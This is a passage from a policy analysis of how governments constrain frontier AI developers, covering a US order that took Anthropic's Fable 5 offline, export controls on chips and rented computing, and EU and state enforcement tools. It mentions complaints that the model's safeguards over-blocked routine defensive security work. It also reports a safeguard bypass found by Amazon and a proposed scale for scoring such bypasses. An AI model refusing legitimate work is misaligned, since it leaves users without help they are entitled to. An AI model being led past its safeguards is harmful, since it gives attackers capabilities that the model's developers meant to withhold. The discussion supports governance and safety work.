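Someone close to Anthropic told Fox Business that officials gave no details in their first call and asked the company to take Fable 5 down within 90 minutes. This person denied that Anthropic had refused to fix anything. In Congress, Kessler would not confirm or deny a report that Amazon's chief executive had raised concerns with the White House. He said the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" and that the government makes its own assessments of frontier models.

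Anthropic disputes the danger, saying it gave the same tasks to other models and found that many weaker ones could identify the same flaws. Every model it tested could produce the same demonstration of the exploit, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 and Anthropic's own small Claude Haiku 4.5. CyberScoop's *US lifting export control restrictions on Anthropic’s Mythos, Fable* also describes the abilities in Amazon's report as "not cutting-edge". Some security professionals had been complaining that Fable 5's safeguards were so strict that they blocked routine defensive work.

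Anthropic has an interest in this result, but its claim is specific enough for others to check, and the government has published no evidence against it. If Anthropic is right, switching off Fable 5 did not deny this particular ability to Chinese intelligence agencies, which could get it from a Chinese model.

A better argument for the government is that a minor bypass found within three days of release made a serious one more likely to follow. CyberScoop reports that Amazon's findings convinced officials that more dangerous bypasses were about to appear. A shutdown was excessive if the danger was as narrow as Anthropic says. But if the danger was broad, the new classifier does not fully explain why the controls ended, because a classifier trained against one known technique may do little against techniques nobody has found yet. CAISI's test results might explain it, but the public has only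 Anthropic's summary, according to which the testers found both the old and new safeguards "extraordinarily strong". That assessment of the old safeguards is hard to reconcile with imposing a worldwide licence requirement because of them.

There is no direct evidence that officials sent the letter to punish Anthropic, but an earlier dispute may have made them quicker to distrust the company. Earlier in 2026 the Defense Department had designated Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" after it refused to let the department use Claude for surveillance or autonomous warfare. Christopher Padilla, who oversaw export controls under George W. Bush, criticised the administration for "ad hoc, transactional policymaking". His criticism applies even if officials were sincere about the danger, because other companies still could not have predicted the decision.

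### What Commerce got

This is strong evidence that a government can quickly change a product made by a known domestic developer. Commerce knew whom to write to, and the company's headquarters and most important assets were within its reach. Anthropic could switch the models off and add a classifier, which CAISI could then test. Only the department's legal authority was in real doubt, and Anthropic did not challenge it in court.

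Anthropic had good commercial reasons not to sue. It was valued at $965 billion in its May funding round and had just filed confidentially to go public. Bove notes that open hostility with the administration could have obstructed the share sale, as could the risk that officials might turn its models off again. A lawsuit might have taken months, with Anthropic's best products offline throughout. The department's leverage in this case was strong enough that it did not have to prove its authority.

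The technical change was modest. Anthropic describes a new classifier around Fable 5 and does not mention retraining the underlying model. Its promises about later models could matter more. Anthropic said it would give the government earlier access to models and safeguards, quickly report significant bypasses, assign staff to work beside government testers, and provide computing power for their research. These commitments are voluntary, and Anthropic can weaken them, as it has weakened others.

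The shutdown also harmed people nobody suspected of wrongdoing. Axios reports that losing the models weakened American allies' cyber capabilities. An order to block the reported technique by a certain date while Fable 5 kept running might have produced the same classifier with much less disruption. But the department was using export law, which restricts who receives something.

Anthropic is now drafting a scale for judging bypasses with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It would score four things:

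- how far the bypass takes an attacker beyond existing tools;
- how many kinds of attack it helps with;
- how little effort is needed to turn it into a real attack;
- how easily someone could find the technique.

According to Anthropic's account, Amazon's bypass would score low on the first two. If the government adopted such a scale, it could announce in advance the score at which it would restrict a model. Developers probably should not set that score, since they lose money whenever a model goes offline.

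### The legal basis

Lutnick relied on two provisions, which Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) examines in detail. Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets Commerce put interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) of the export regulations lets BIS tell a company that it needs a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence users in certain countries. It is doubtful that these provisions authorise everything in the letter.

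Export law covers commodities, software and technology. It defines technology as information, such as the plans for a missile engine, that is needed to develop, produce or use an item. Mayer Brown points out that Lutnick did not identify any item that Fable 5 or Mythos 5 is needed to develop, produce or use. If the models themselves were the controlled item, this was the first time Commerce had treated a model, rather than its weights or source code, as technology.

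Remote access is an even harder problem for the government. A user in Toronto who sends Fable 5 a question receives text, while the weights stay on the server. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS said that using software remotely is not an export if the user doesn't receive the technology or source code. Those opinions are still on its website. A bill before Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, would give BIS power over remote access, which suggests that the bill's supporters doubted BIS already had it.

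The letter was also unusually broad. The military intelligence provision concerns particular countries, but Lutnick's requirement covered British hospitals as well as Russian agencies. The government could argue that the breadth is needed because a spy might borrow or steal an innocent customer's account. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities give the finding of risk some factual basis, but calls a licence requirement for every foreign person "without precedent".

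Four members of the House, two from each party, asked in *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (18 June 2026) whether Commerce had followed the interagency and public notice process that the 2018 act requires for identifying emerging technologies. They also asked whether other public models had the same abilities and what Anthropic would have to do to get the order lifted. In July Kessler confirmed that there had been no interagency review and said that none was required.

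A court might have settled some of this. On 23 June Legion LegalTech, a legal technology company with employees in Canada that had built its platform on Fable 5, sued the government in Washington (The Next Web, 2026). It asked the court to cancel the directive and signalled that it would seek an injunction against enforcement. MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026) reports that the company's main argument is that the government exceeded its powers under the Export Control Reform Act. This argument is sensible because the act exempts most decisions under it from the ordinary statute for challenging federal agencies. Legion also claimed that each day without the model disrupted its business, although Gizmodo's *Someone Is Suing the U.S* points out that Fable 5 had been available for just over three days.

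Commerce withdrew the controls a week after Legion sued, and there is no public sign of a ruling. Courts usually dismiss a case once there is no order left to cancel. Legion could argue that Commerce might send another letter at any time, but it would have to persuade a judge that this was a real prospect. Until a court rules on such a letter, BIS and developers can continue to disagree about whether BIS has the power to issue one.

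### The voluntary review after June

On 26 June, the day Lutnick partly restored Mythos 5, OpenAI limited the release of its new model, GPT-5.6. OpenAI had shown the government what the model could do, and the government asked the company to release it first to a small group of trusted partners whose names officials had received. OpenAI called this a "short-term step" while it worked with the administration on a repeatable process. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) reports that the restricted stage lasted two weeks.

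The government didn't need to send a letter to intervene in OpenAI's case. ARI considers the two interventions together a de facto licensing scheme, and Kessler's testimony supports that description. When asked how the government could make the next laboratory come forward, he replied that BIS could restrict the models of a company that skipped the June order's procedure, and that the industry now knew this. Developers can legally decline the review, but they have seen from Anthropic's case that the government can restrict their models.

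The administration finished the framework by its 1 August deadline and invited the industry to a briefing on 4 August. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta had not seen the details beforehand, according to Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework*. In September OpenAI's chief executive said the company had submitted its Astra model for review and called the process "productive". Outsiders cannot check this account because neither side has to publish the results or disclose that a review took place, as CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* explains.

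The framework was still unpublished in mid-October. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) lists basic questions that remained open, including which models the framework covers, who may read it and whether developers may also share their models with foreign governments. A coalition of groups from the left and right has asked the White House to publish it. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that open-source developers were largely left out of the preview. A big company that has read the rules can prepare for the review months ahead, which a newcomer cannot do.

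Blaze Media's *Trump writes new rules to stop rogue AI* (2026), relaying reporting by Axios, describes leaked details of a framework that covers closed models and exempts open-source ones. If that is accurate, the exemption is hard to justify on security grounds, because a developer cannot switch off downloaded weights the way Anthropic switched off Fable 5.

In October Trump also created a "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate federal policy. It is due to report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days, around the start of February 2027, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026).

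The government could publish criteria without revealing its tests. De Mooy points to encryption, where officials published the key lengths that brought a product under export control but kept their assessment methods secret. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could put models with certain technical features into 0Y521, a holding category for items not yet permanently placed on the export control list. Every developer would then know what the government was worried about.

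Choosing the threshold would be harder than it was for encryption. A key has a definite length, whereas a model's measured hacking ability depends on how testers prompt it, what tools they give it and how long they let it work. BIS would have to specify those conditions too, and revise them as testers learned to get better results from the same model. With even a rough threshold, Anthropic would have known before 9 June whether it needed permission to release Fable 5.

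## Export controls on chips and rented computing

Lutnick's letter worked because Anthropic's headquarters and most important assets are in the United States. Zhipu, a Beijing developer that also trades as Z.ai, would have little reason to obey such a letter. But Zhipu needs huge numbers of chips, and American companies design most of the best ones. The United States has tried to exploit this kind of dependence since October 2022, when it first required licences to export advanced AI chips to China.

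### Why a government can withhold chips

Girish Sastry, Lennart Heim, Haydn Belfield and colleagues argue in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that computing hardware is easier to govern than the other things a developer needs, such as data and algorithms. One reason is that officials can count chips. Chips have known speeds, so someone who knows that a company has 30,000 of them can estimate how much training it could do in three months. Chips are also excludable, meaning that a supplier can keep them from a particular buyer. A company that is refused chips has to find them elsewhere, whereas anyone can copy a published algorithm.

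The supply of advanced AI chips is concentrated in a few companies. Nvidia and AMD design most of those sold outside China, and TSMC in Taiwan manufactures the vast majority of Nvidia's. TSMC depends on ASML, a Dutch company and the only maker of the most advanced machines for printing circuits onto silicon. A government that can influence these companies can affect developers worldwide, including many it could not sue.

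### From a name to a refused shipment

The Entity List is the US government's list of foreign organisations that cannot receive controlled goods without a licence. A listing works in four steps:

1. BIS publishes the organisation's name, its known aliases and a reason for the listing.
2. Exporters check their customers against the list. If a customer is on it, the exporter needs a licence to sell it anything the listing covers.
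3. The exporter can apply, but officials usually start from a presumption of denial, so many exporters will not bother.
4. An exporter that ships anyway risks fines, prosecution and the loss of its own export rights.

American law can apply to a chip made in Taiwan even if the chip never enters the United States. It does so through a foreign direct product rule, which covers certain foreign goods made with American technology. The Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC could in theory ignore the rule, but it would risk losing the American tools and customers it depends on.

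The list contains legal entities, and a company can own or create many of them. BIS listed Inspur, China's largest server maker, in 2023. On one day in March 2025 it added 80 organisations, including six Inspur subsidiaries, some of which had helped their parent get around the first listing, according to Tom's Hardware's *US expands China trade blacklist, closes subsidiary loopholes*. Exporters can easily look up a published name, but finding out who owns an unfamiliar company in a third country is harder.

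### Zhipu after its listing

BIS added Zhipu to the Entity List in January 2025, saying that the company's AI research advanced China's military modernisation. Zhipu kept releasing models, including GLM-4.5 in July 2025 and GLM-5 in February 2026. By June 2026 its GLM-5.2, running on Huawei chips, led the open-weight rankings, as James reports in *Chinese Z.ai's latest model tops AI ranking charts* (2026). In August Zhipu released GLM-5.3-Flash and said that more than 100,000 Chinese-made chips served all of the model's users, as the state newspaper Global Times reported in *Zhipu AI releases GLM-5.3-Flash model, powered by 100,000 domestically made chips*. Zhipu would not confirm who had supplied the chips.

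Zhipu's business also grew despite the listing. Nearly 7 million users had registered for its developer platform by August, about 2 million more than in early July, according to TechNode's *Zhipu’s API User Base Nears 7 Million* (2026). In September the company completed a financing round of around $5 billion, according to TechNode's *Z.ai completes around US$5 billion financing for next-generation GLM models* (2026).

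Zhipu's claim about the 100,000 chips concerns serving a finished model, which is easier than training one. A company can answer users' questions on many small groups of chips, with little communication between groups. In a large training run, thousands of chips have to exchange results constantly for weeks, and a fault in one can hold up the rest.

Chinese developers have trained smaller models on domestic chips. Zhipu said in January 2026 that it had trained an image generator, GLM-Image, entirely on Huawei hardware. *JuZhou 1.0 Technical Report* (2026) describes another image model, whose developers used 224 Chinese AI chips and needed "substantial software engineering" to get their training software working on them. At 40% of their peak speed, those chips would take about 180 years to perform 10²⁶ operations. JuZhou therefore shows that Chinese hardware can train a useful model, but it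 is weak evidence about whether that hardware can train a frontier one.

Zhipu's next flagship model, GLM-5.5, was due in November 2026 but is running late. VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026) cites a Reuters source who said that new American limits on overseas computing could delay the release until the first quarter of 2027 or later. If so, Zhipu probably still relies on rented foreign chips for some of its largest training runs, because limits on overseas data centres would hardly delay a company that trained all its models on Huawei chips in China.

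It is hard to tell how much of any delay comes from the listing. When BIS listed Zhipu, selling advanced chips to any buyer in China already required a licence. The listing covered a wider range of goods and made licences more likely to be refused, but Zhipu could not have freely bought Nvidia's best chips even if it had not been listed.

VOA cites a person familiar with the operations of Moonshot, another Chinese developer, who said that the gap between its major releases could grow from about six months to more than a year if it lost all its overseas computing. That would be a worst case, since the new limits allow some renting without a licence.

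A delay does not by itself make a model safer. BIS did not ask Zhipu to fix a safeguard or run a test. A listed company can petition for removal, but Zhipu has no reason to expect that better safety work would succeed, because BIS listed it for military reasons. A chip shortage might even make safety worse, because a developer may cut its testing first. The developer also has more reason to distil other companies' models. Anthropic said in September that it had disrupted unauthorised distillation by several Chinese developers, including Zhipu and Moonshot. Moonshot denies that distillation produced the gains in its Kimi K3 model.

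Slower progress could still help indirectly by giving governments and safety researchers more time. That benefit depends on what they do with the time and on whether developers who are not slowed down take more care.

### Smuggled chips

Export controls delay a developer less if chips reach it illegally. In 2025 Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers had taken between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips to China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. If the chips were all H100s in one data centre, 140,000 of them could complete a training run of 10²⁶ operations in about three weeks, while 10,000 would take more than nine months. The range is therefore consistent both with controls that still slow developers despite smuggling and with controls that barely work.

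Smuggled chips usually pass through intermediaries outside China, whose orders look ordinary to the supplier. In December 2025 the Justice Department announced a case against people who had exported or tried to export at least $160 million of Nvidia chips. At an assumed $30,000 each, that is about 5,000 chips, or less than 4% of the median estimate of the number smuggled in 2024.

The case of Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company that bought billions of dollars of Nvidia chips, suggests that enforcement can come long after detection. The Commerce Department began investigating the company in 2024 after noticing suspicious activity, according to The Free Press Journal's *US Blacklists Megaspeed, Six Affiliates As Jensen Huang Returns As Nvidia CEO*. In May 2025 investigators asked Nvidia for its records of sales to Megaspeed, and in June Nvidia put the company on its internal "no-sell" list.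 The department did not add Megaspeed to the Entity List until 23 November 2026, about 17 months later.

The US government acted against Megaspeed only after a scandal. In late October 2026, The New York Times reported that a former Megaspeed executive had a close relationship with Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and that US intelligence officials considered the executive a Chinese intelligence asset. China denies this, and Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Huang resigned on 12 November and returned 11 days later, after President Trump had lobbied Nvidia's board. The Commerce Department listed Megaspeed the same day.

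Commerce also named six other firms in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand. One was a Singapore unit of Alibaba, which denied diverting chips, as Eastland and Diaz report in *US blacklists Megaspeed, firm at centre of Nvidia chip-smuggling probe*. These were the first additions to the list since October 2025. The government had held off listing DeepSeek, according to The Korea Times' *US blacklists Megaspeed cloud company linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026), even though DeepSeek is one of the best-known Chinese AI companies and officials could easily identify it.

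Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, doubts that the Megaspeed listing has any effect, because BIS left out "Footnote 4", a marker that extends a listing to more foreign-made goods, and Nvidia's chips come from Taiwan. BIS replies that exporting any advanced AI chip to Megaspeed is now illegal wherever it was made, according to Gulf News' *Megaspeed hit with US trade ban*. BIS seems to have the better argument, because a separate rule already applies to advanced AI chips worldwide. The listing also replaces an ordinary licence review with a presumption of denial, according to Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips*. Leaving out Footnote 4 could still matter for less powerful foreign-made products.

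### Chips the government approved

In December 2025 Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200, a chip one generation behind its Blackwell line, to approved Chinese customers in return for 25% of the revenue. A rule published in January 2026 replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review.

In November the House Foreign Affairs Committee released the licensing records. Companies had asked to sell 3.4 million Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese buyers, and BIS had approved 879,868 of them, about 26%, by May 2026 (Mathur, *Nvidia and AMD cleared for massive AI chip exports to China*, 2026). Tencent could buy 150,000 and Alibaba 75,000, although both are on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies.

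None of the approved chips had shipped by May. Kessler, the head of BIS, said in July that shipments had begun but were very few, according to Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China* (2026). Nvidia has since stopped selling H200s to China. Early in the year, Chinese officials had discouraged companies from buying the H200, so American policy was probably not the only obstacle. If Beijing would rather its companies bought Huawei chips, Washington has less bargaining power when it offers licences.

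The approvals also seem to have conflicted with the Entity List. The Straits Times' *Nvidia lawyer says Chinese tech giants gave US government feedback* (2026) cites a Reuters report that a Chinese university with military ties bought H200s in October 2026 despite being on the list.

### Renting a chip abroad

Until November 2026 a Chinese developer could legally avoid most of these obstacles by renting chips abroad. The rules covered chips shipped to China, and chips shipped anywhere to companies headquartered in China. A Malaysian company could still buy chips, install them in Malaysia and rent them over the internet to a customer in Beijing, because the chips never entered China and BIS had long said that using a computer remotely was not an export. A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) describes this gap.

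BIS released an interim rule on 16 November that closes much of this gap, and it took effect three days later. The rule regulates the chips in the data centre, which avoids the question of whether renting is an export. An exporter needs a licence if it knows its chips are going to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that will provide a large amount of computing to a company headquartered in China or certain other countries. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), a data centre that already has the chips also needs permission to start selling such a customer that much computing.

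"Large" means more than 12 million in total processing performance (TPP). A chip's TPP is its peak speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works with. An H100 performs almost 2,000 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, which gives it a TPP of nearly 16,000. The threshold is therefore about 750 H100s, as The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) reports. Under the assumptions used earlier for New York's threshold, 750 chips could perform almost 10²⁵ operations in a year but would need more than ten years to perform 10²⁶. A Chinese developer can still rent enough computing for research and modest training runs, but not for a competitive frontier model.

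The rule blocks some obvious ways around it. BIS adds together the capacity of data centres that share a workload, so developers cannot avoid the rule by splitting a training run between linked sites. They cannot avoid it by using an intermediary either, because the supplier has to identify the company that benefits, not just its direct customer. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains that if a data centre refuses to provide information about its customers, the law presumes that the supplier knows of a forbidden use. Nvidia therefore has a reason to question data centres about their customers, which BIS has too few staff to do everywhere.

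BIS also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where it sees a high risk of diversion. American companies can ship to their own data centres there without a licence if they report monthly. Another exemption covers computing used only for commercial recommender systems, which choose the products or videos a user sees. A dishonest customer could claim this exemption for other work, although anyone who uses it must file with BIS.

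Data centres that were already serving large Chinese customers have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence. BIS will decide case by case, so the rule may be much less strict than a ban. Enforcement against foreign operators will depend on whether they want more American chips. If a Malaysian company has all the chips it needs and no assets in the United States, BIS has little to withhold from it.

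The Remote Access Security Act, which the House has passed, would give BIS direct authority over rented computing. Kasanmascheff explains in *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China* (2026) that Commerce could require a licence for remote access to controlled equipment if it decided that the use posed a serious risk to national security or foreign policy. BIS would have a stronger legal basis for requiring a licence because it would no longer have to tie the requirement to a shipment of chips or a change in how a data centre uses them.

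### Location checks and the defence bill

A chip can be moved after an honest sale, and BIS would normally find out only by sending someone to check. The Chip Security Act would direct the Commerce Department to require a tracking mechanism on exported advanced chips.

One way to check location uses the speed of light. A trusted server sends a message to the chip, which signs a reply with a secret key stored inside it. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If a server in Singapore gets the reply within 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,000 kilometres away. Shenzhen is about 2,600 kilometres from Singapore, so a reply from there would take at least 26 milliseconds. A slow reply proves less, since network congestion may have caused the delay. The method fails if someone can extract the key and use it in another device.

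Nvidia and other companies had called tracking chips untested and possibly infeasible. But according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, Nvidia announced on 30 November that specialist AI cloud companies outside the United States would have to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track where chips are. This quick change of position suggests that Nvidia had objected more to being required to track chips than to the technical difficulty. A location check can confirm that a chip is still in Singapore, but not whether its user is in Beijing, so BIS would also need the rule on rented computing.

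By 4 December congressional leaders had agreed to attach three measures to the annual defence bill, according to Eastland:

- The Chip Security Act would require location tracking or inventory monitoring.
- The AI Overwatch Act would block sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months and restrict Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips.
- The Match Act would restrict sales of chipmaking equipment to China. Negotiators softened it, so that companies such as ASML would need permission to service restricted machines in China but would not face a complete ban.

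The negotiators had not released the final text, and neither house had voted on it, so details could still change. Accounts of AI Overwatch already differ. Lau and colleagues describe a version that would permanently ban sales of the most advanced chips. The Remote Access Security Act is not one of the three measures. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century, so the three are much more likely to become law as part of it than on their own. But negotiators removed a similar chip measure from last year's bill after Nvidia and the White House opposed it.

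### Safety conditions on chips

A government that can block chip exports could also allow them on condition that the buyer develops AI more safely. The January rule on H200s attached conditions to export licences. According to Nextgov's *Lawmakers worry over new rule that will allow sales of Nvidia's H200* (2026), the Chinese buyer had to screen its customers, and an independent US laboratory had to test the chips. The rule set no comparable conditions on the models that buyers would train.

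If a Chinese developer wanted 20,000 chips, BIS could license them in four batches of 5,000 and approve each batch only after inspectors had confirmed that the developer tests whether its models can help with biological weapons. The threat of withholding chips would weaken with each delivery and disappear after the last. Rented computing suits such conditions better, because a data centre can cut off a customer who breaks them. The case-by-case licences under the November rule would be a good way to try this.

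Inspections would need the cooperation of the Chinese developer, and probably of its government. Chinese companies have at least been willing to discuss conditions. According to The Straits Times, Nvidia's top lawyer told Congress that Alibaba and ByteDance had suggested changes to the proposed H200 terms. Lawmakers treated this as a scandal. Officials should not let the buyers write the terms, but if the aim were safer development, they would need to know which terms the buyers could accept.

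The bigger difficulty is that Congress wants to deny China access to chips. The House Intelligence Committee's *Chairmen Crawford Mast Statement on Joint Briefing on Tech Competition with China* (2026) credits chip controls with strengthening America's lead and calls for "ending Beijing's access to U.S. and allied technology". A government can't offer chips as a reward for safer development if its law forbids the sale. If the AI Overwatch Act passes, BIS could attach safety conditions only to older chips and whatever computing the law still lets Chinese companies rent.

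Both approaches may also drive developers towards suppliers that the US government cannot control. Huang repeated this argument to Congress on 1 December, saying that keeping Nvidia out of China gives Huawei a protected home market where it can grow and improve its chips, according to The Business Times' *Nvidia’s scandal gives US Congress the mandate to lock in export controls*. Huang profits from sales to China, but his argument fits Zhipu's turn to domestic chips and the $5 billion Zhipu raised while on the Entity List, some of which may well go to Chinese chipmakers.

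Supporters of controls can reply that China would back Huawei anyway, and that controls on chipmaking equipment limit Huawei's supply of chips. Changing supplier is also difficult. *On the Limitations of Non-GPU AI Accelerators for Large-Model Inference* (2026), a field study of Huawei's Ascend chips, found that a widely used program for serving models had only some of the features on Ascend that it has on Nvidia hardware. Paul Triolo, a consultant quoted by VOA, says China's chip industry still struggles to supply enough computing for training. He expects 2027 to be critical in showing whether Chinese systems can sustain long training runs at close to the performance of leading Western developers.

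For now, American chips probably still give Washington real leverage over Chinese frontier developers. It probably has more over Moonshot and Alibaba, which Triolo says rely heavily on overseas data centres, than over Zhipu. That leverage is likely to shrink, because a developer that has rewritten its training software for Huawei chips has already done much of the work of switching and will place less value on an offer of Nvidia chips with safety conditions.

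## Corrective orders and fines

A corrective order is a binding instruction to a named developer to change, restrict or withdraw a system, usually backed by a fine. It tells the developer which fault to repair. The US government has not done this with Zhipu, although it can slow the company down by withholding chips. The European Union has the most complete procedure for issuing corrective orders to developers of general-purpose models. Congress has not passed anything similar for frontier models, although its members drafted several versions in the second half of 2026.

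### The European procedure

The European Commission gained the power to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models on 2 August 2026. New models had already had to comply for a year, and developers have until August 2027 to bring older ones into line. The Commission's AI Office does most of the work, using four articles of the Act:

- Under Article 91, the Commission can demand documents and information. Its request has to state a purpose, a deadline and the possible fines for a false or incomplete answer.
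- Under Article 92, the office can evaluate the model itself if the documents don't settle whether the developer complies, or if it needs to investigate a systemic risk. It can hire independent experts and ask for access through the developer's interface or by other technical means, including source code.
- Under Article 93, the Commission can request that the developer comply with its duties, reduce a risk, restrict the model's availability, or withdraw or recall it.
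- Under Article 101, it can fine the developer up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The percentage becomes the higher figure once turnover passes €500 million.

Suppose the Act's scientific panel of independent experts warns the AI Office that a model gives unusually good advice on growing a dangerous virus. The office asks for the developer's test results, finds that they cover only English prompts, and runs its own tests in French and Arabic. If these raise a "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk, the Commission can request a remedy such as a better classifier. It may talk to the developer first, and if the developer offers a fix, the Commission can make the offer binding.

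The Commission can fine a developer for ignoring a request under Article 93 or for refusing access for an evaluation. The developer can respond to preliminary findings before the Commission imposes a fine, and the EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the amount.

Article 93 lets the Commission request compliance with the duties on documentation, copyright and legal representation, but oddly does not list the duties on testing and reducing systemic risk. For those, the Commission has to show a serious concern through an evaluation before it can request mitigation. It could still fine a developer for skipping its risk tests, but a fine does not specify which tests to run.

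The Commission sent more than 30 information requests in August 2026, using only the lightest of these powers, and accounts of them mention no withdrawal or fine. A fine by now would have been unusually quick. Under its separate law on online platforms, the Commission opened a case against X in December 2023 and took two years to reach its first fine, of €120 million. A frontier developer might replace its model several times in that period, so the Commission would do better to seek binding commitments early, while the faulty model is still in use.

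### Holding developers to their own promises

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, lets companies write more of their own rules. A large frontier developer has to write, publish and follow a safety framework. California's Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee (2025) noted that the bill sets no particular standards for these disclosures. Developers have to explain "whether and how" they assess and manage catastrophic risks.

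Once a developer publishes a promise, breaking it is a violation. Suppose a company's framework says that outside biologists will test every new frontier model before release, and the company then releases one without the test. The attorney general could seek a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, according to Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law*. If the framework had said the company "may consult outside biologists where appropriate", the same release would probably have been lawful. The law therefore gives cautious legal departments a reason to make every promise as vague as possible.

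The attorney general can also act if a developer publishes no framework, misleads the public about catastrophic risk, or fails to report a critical safety incident in time. In California, such a report is normally due within 15 days, compared with three days in New York.

New York's RAISE Act, which is not yet in force, will similarly hold developers accountable for their frameworks, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

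In February 2026, a watchdog group called the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking California law. OpenAI had just released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it treated as a high cybersecurity risk. The group said OpenAI's framework required safeguards against misalignment in such a model, and that OpenAI had not applied them. OpenAI replied that it needed those safeguards only if the model could also work autonomously for long periods, but conceded that its wording was ambiguous. There is no public sign that the attorney general has sued. If he did, he would have to argue about the meaning of a text that OpenAI wrote and could later clarify in its own favour.

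A developer can also change the promise itself. SB 53 requires the developer to publish a material change within 30 days and give its reasons, but not to get the state's consent. The best-known example is Anthropic's revision of its Responsible Scaling Policy, although that document is voluntary. Earlier versions committed the company to pausing if its safeguards fell short of what a model's abilities required. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that commitment, and Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. It argued that if only careful developers paused, those with the weakest protections would set the pace.

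Anthropic had published a separate compliance framework for SB 53 in December 2025, so rewriting the voluntary policy did not breach it. But having two documents gives a developer another way to limit its legal risk. It can put its ambitious promises in the voluntary policy and more modest ones in the framework, which the attorney general can enforce.

A ban on weakening frameworks would probably make this worse, because developers would promise as little as possible from the start. Some revisions are justified, since nobody writing a policy in 2023 could foresee which tests would be useful in 2026. It would be better for the government to set a minimum that every framework must meet and let developers revise anything above it.

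### How large a fine has to be

The economist Gary Becker published the standard analysis of deterrence in 1968. In its simplest form, a fine deters a company that cares only about money if

p × F > G

where p is the probability that the company will have to pay, F is the fine, and G is what it gains by breaking the rule.

A developer with a turnover of $20 billion would face a maximum EU fine of $600 million. If it could gain $150 million by skipping a safety measure and launching early, the measure would be worth taking only if the company expected more than a 25% chance (150 ÷ 600) of the full fine.

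That estimate of what the EU can deter is generous because it assumes the maximum fine. If the company expects a fine of a tenth of the maximum, or $60 million, it would be $90 million better off even if it were certain to be punished. Delay also weakens deterrence. If the company expects to pay the full $600 million in three years, and discounts future money at 10% a year, the fine is equivalent to about $450 million today. The probability of punishment needed to deter it then rises to about 33%.

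California's $1 million fine is far too small to deter this developer. Even if the developer were certain to be fined, a single fine would deter only violations that gained it less than $1 million. To outweigh a gain of $150 million, the attorney general would need to prove more than 150 separate violations, and it is unclear how many a court would count in one missed test.

The formula leaves out some consequences that companies take seriously. Anthropic complied with the Commerce Department in June without any fine, partly because its share sale was at stake. A developer publicly found to have broken its own safety rules could also lose customers and staff. But a developer may believe that reaching a much stronger model first is worth tens of billions of dollars. No fine within the EU's limit would stop that developer, so the Commission would have to restrict or withdraw the model.

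An order also raises p. Before it issues an order, an authority has to discover the violation and prove that a general rule covers it. Once the order is issued, the authority knows which company to watch and what that company has to do. If it has ordered a withdrawal, it has to prove little beyond the fact that the model is still on sale.

### Emergency orders in the FRONTIER Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte (R-CA) and Lori Trahan (D-MA) introduced the FRONTIER Act in the House on 23 July 2026 (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). The bill grew out of a broader draft, the Great American AI Act, whose frontier provisions closely track the laws of California, New York and Illinois, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

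The July bill would add minimum requirements for safety frameworks, which the state laws lack. A new under secretary of commerce for AI security would have 180 days to write them, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). The framework duty would apply to frontier developers that have over $50 million in revenue and have spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years. Breaking it could cost up to $1 million per violation per day, so a company would have to be in continuous violation for about 150 days to lose the $150 million in the example above.

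Developers with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending would also have to hire a licensed verifier. At least every six months, the verifier would judge whether the company's safety measures are adequate and recommend corrections. Under the bill, measures are adequate if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. This test is loose, because a model with a 1% chance of causing $1 billion in damage has an expected cost of $10 million and could pass with expected benefits of $11 million. The people who benefit may also not be those who bear the risk.

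If new information overturns the verifier's earlier approval, the bill gives the verifier seven days to report the problem. The developer then has seven days to describe its fix, and the verifier has another seven to say whether the fix is good enough. The under secretary receives the developer's response and the verifier's opinion no later than 21 days after the developer got the report. An unfavourable opinion does not appear to bind the developer by itself. If the danger is imminent, the verifier must refer the case to the commerce secretary within 72 hours.

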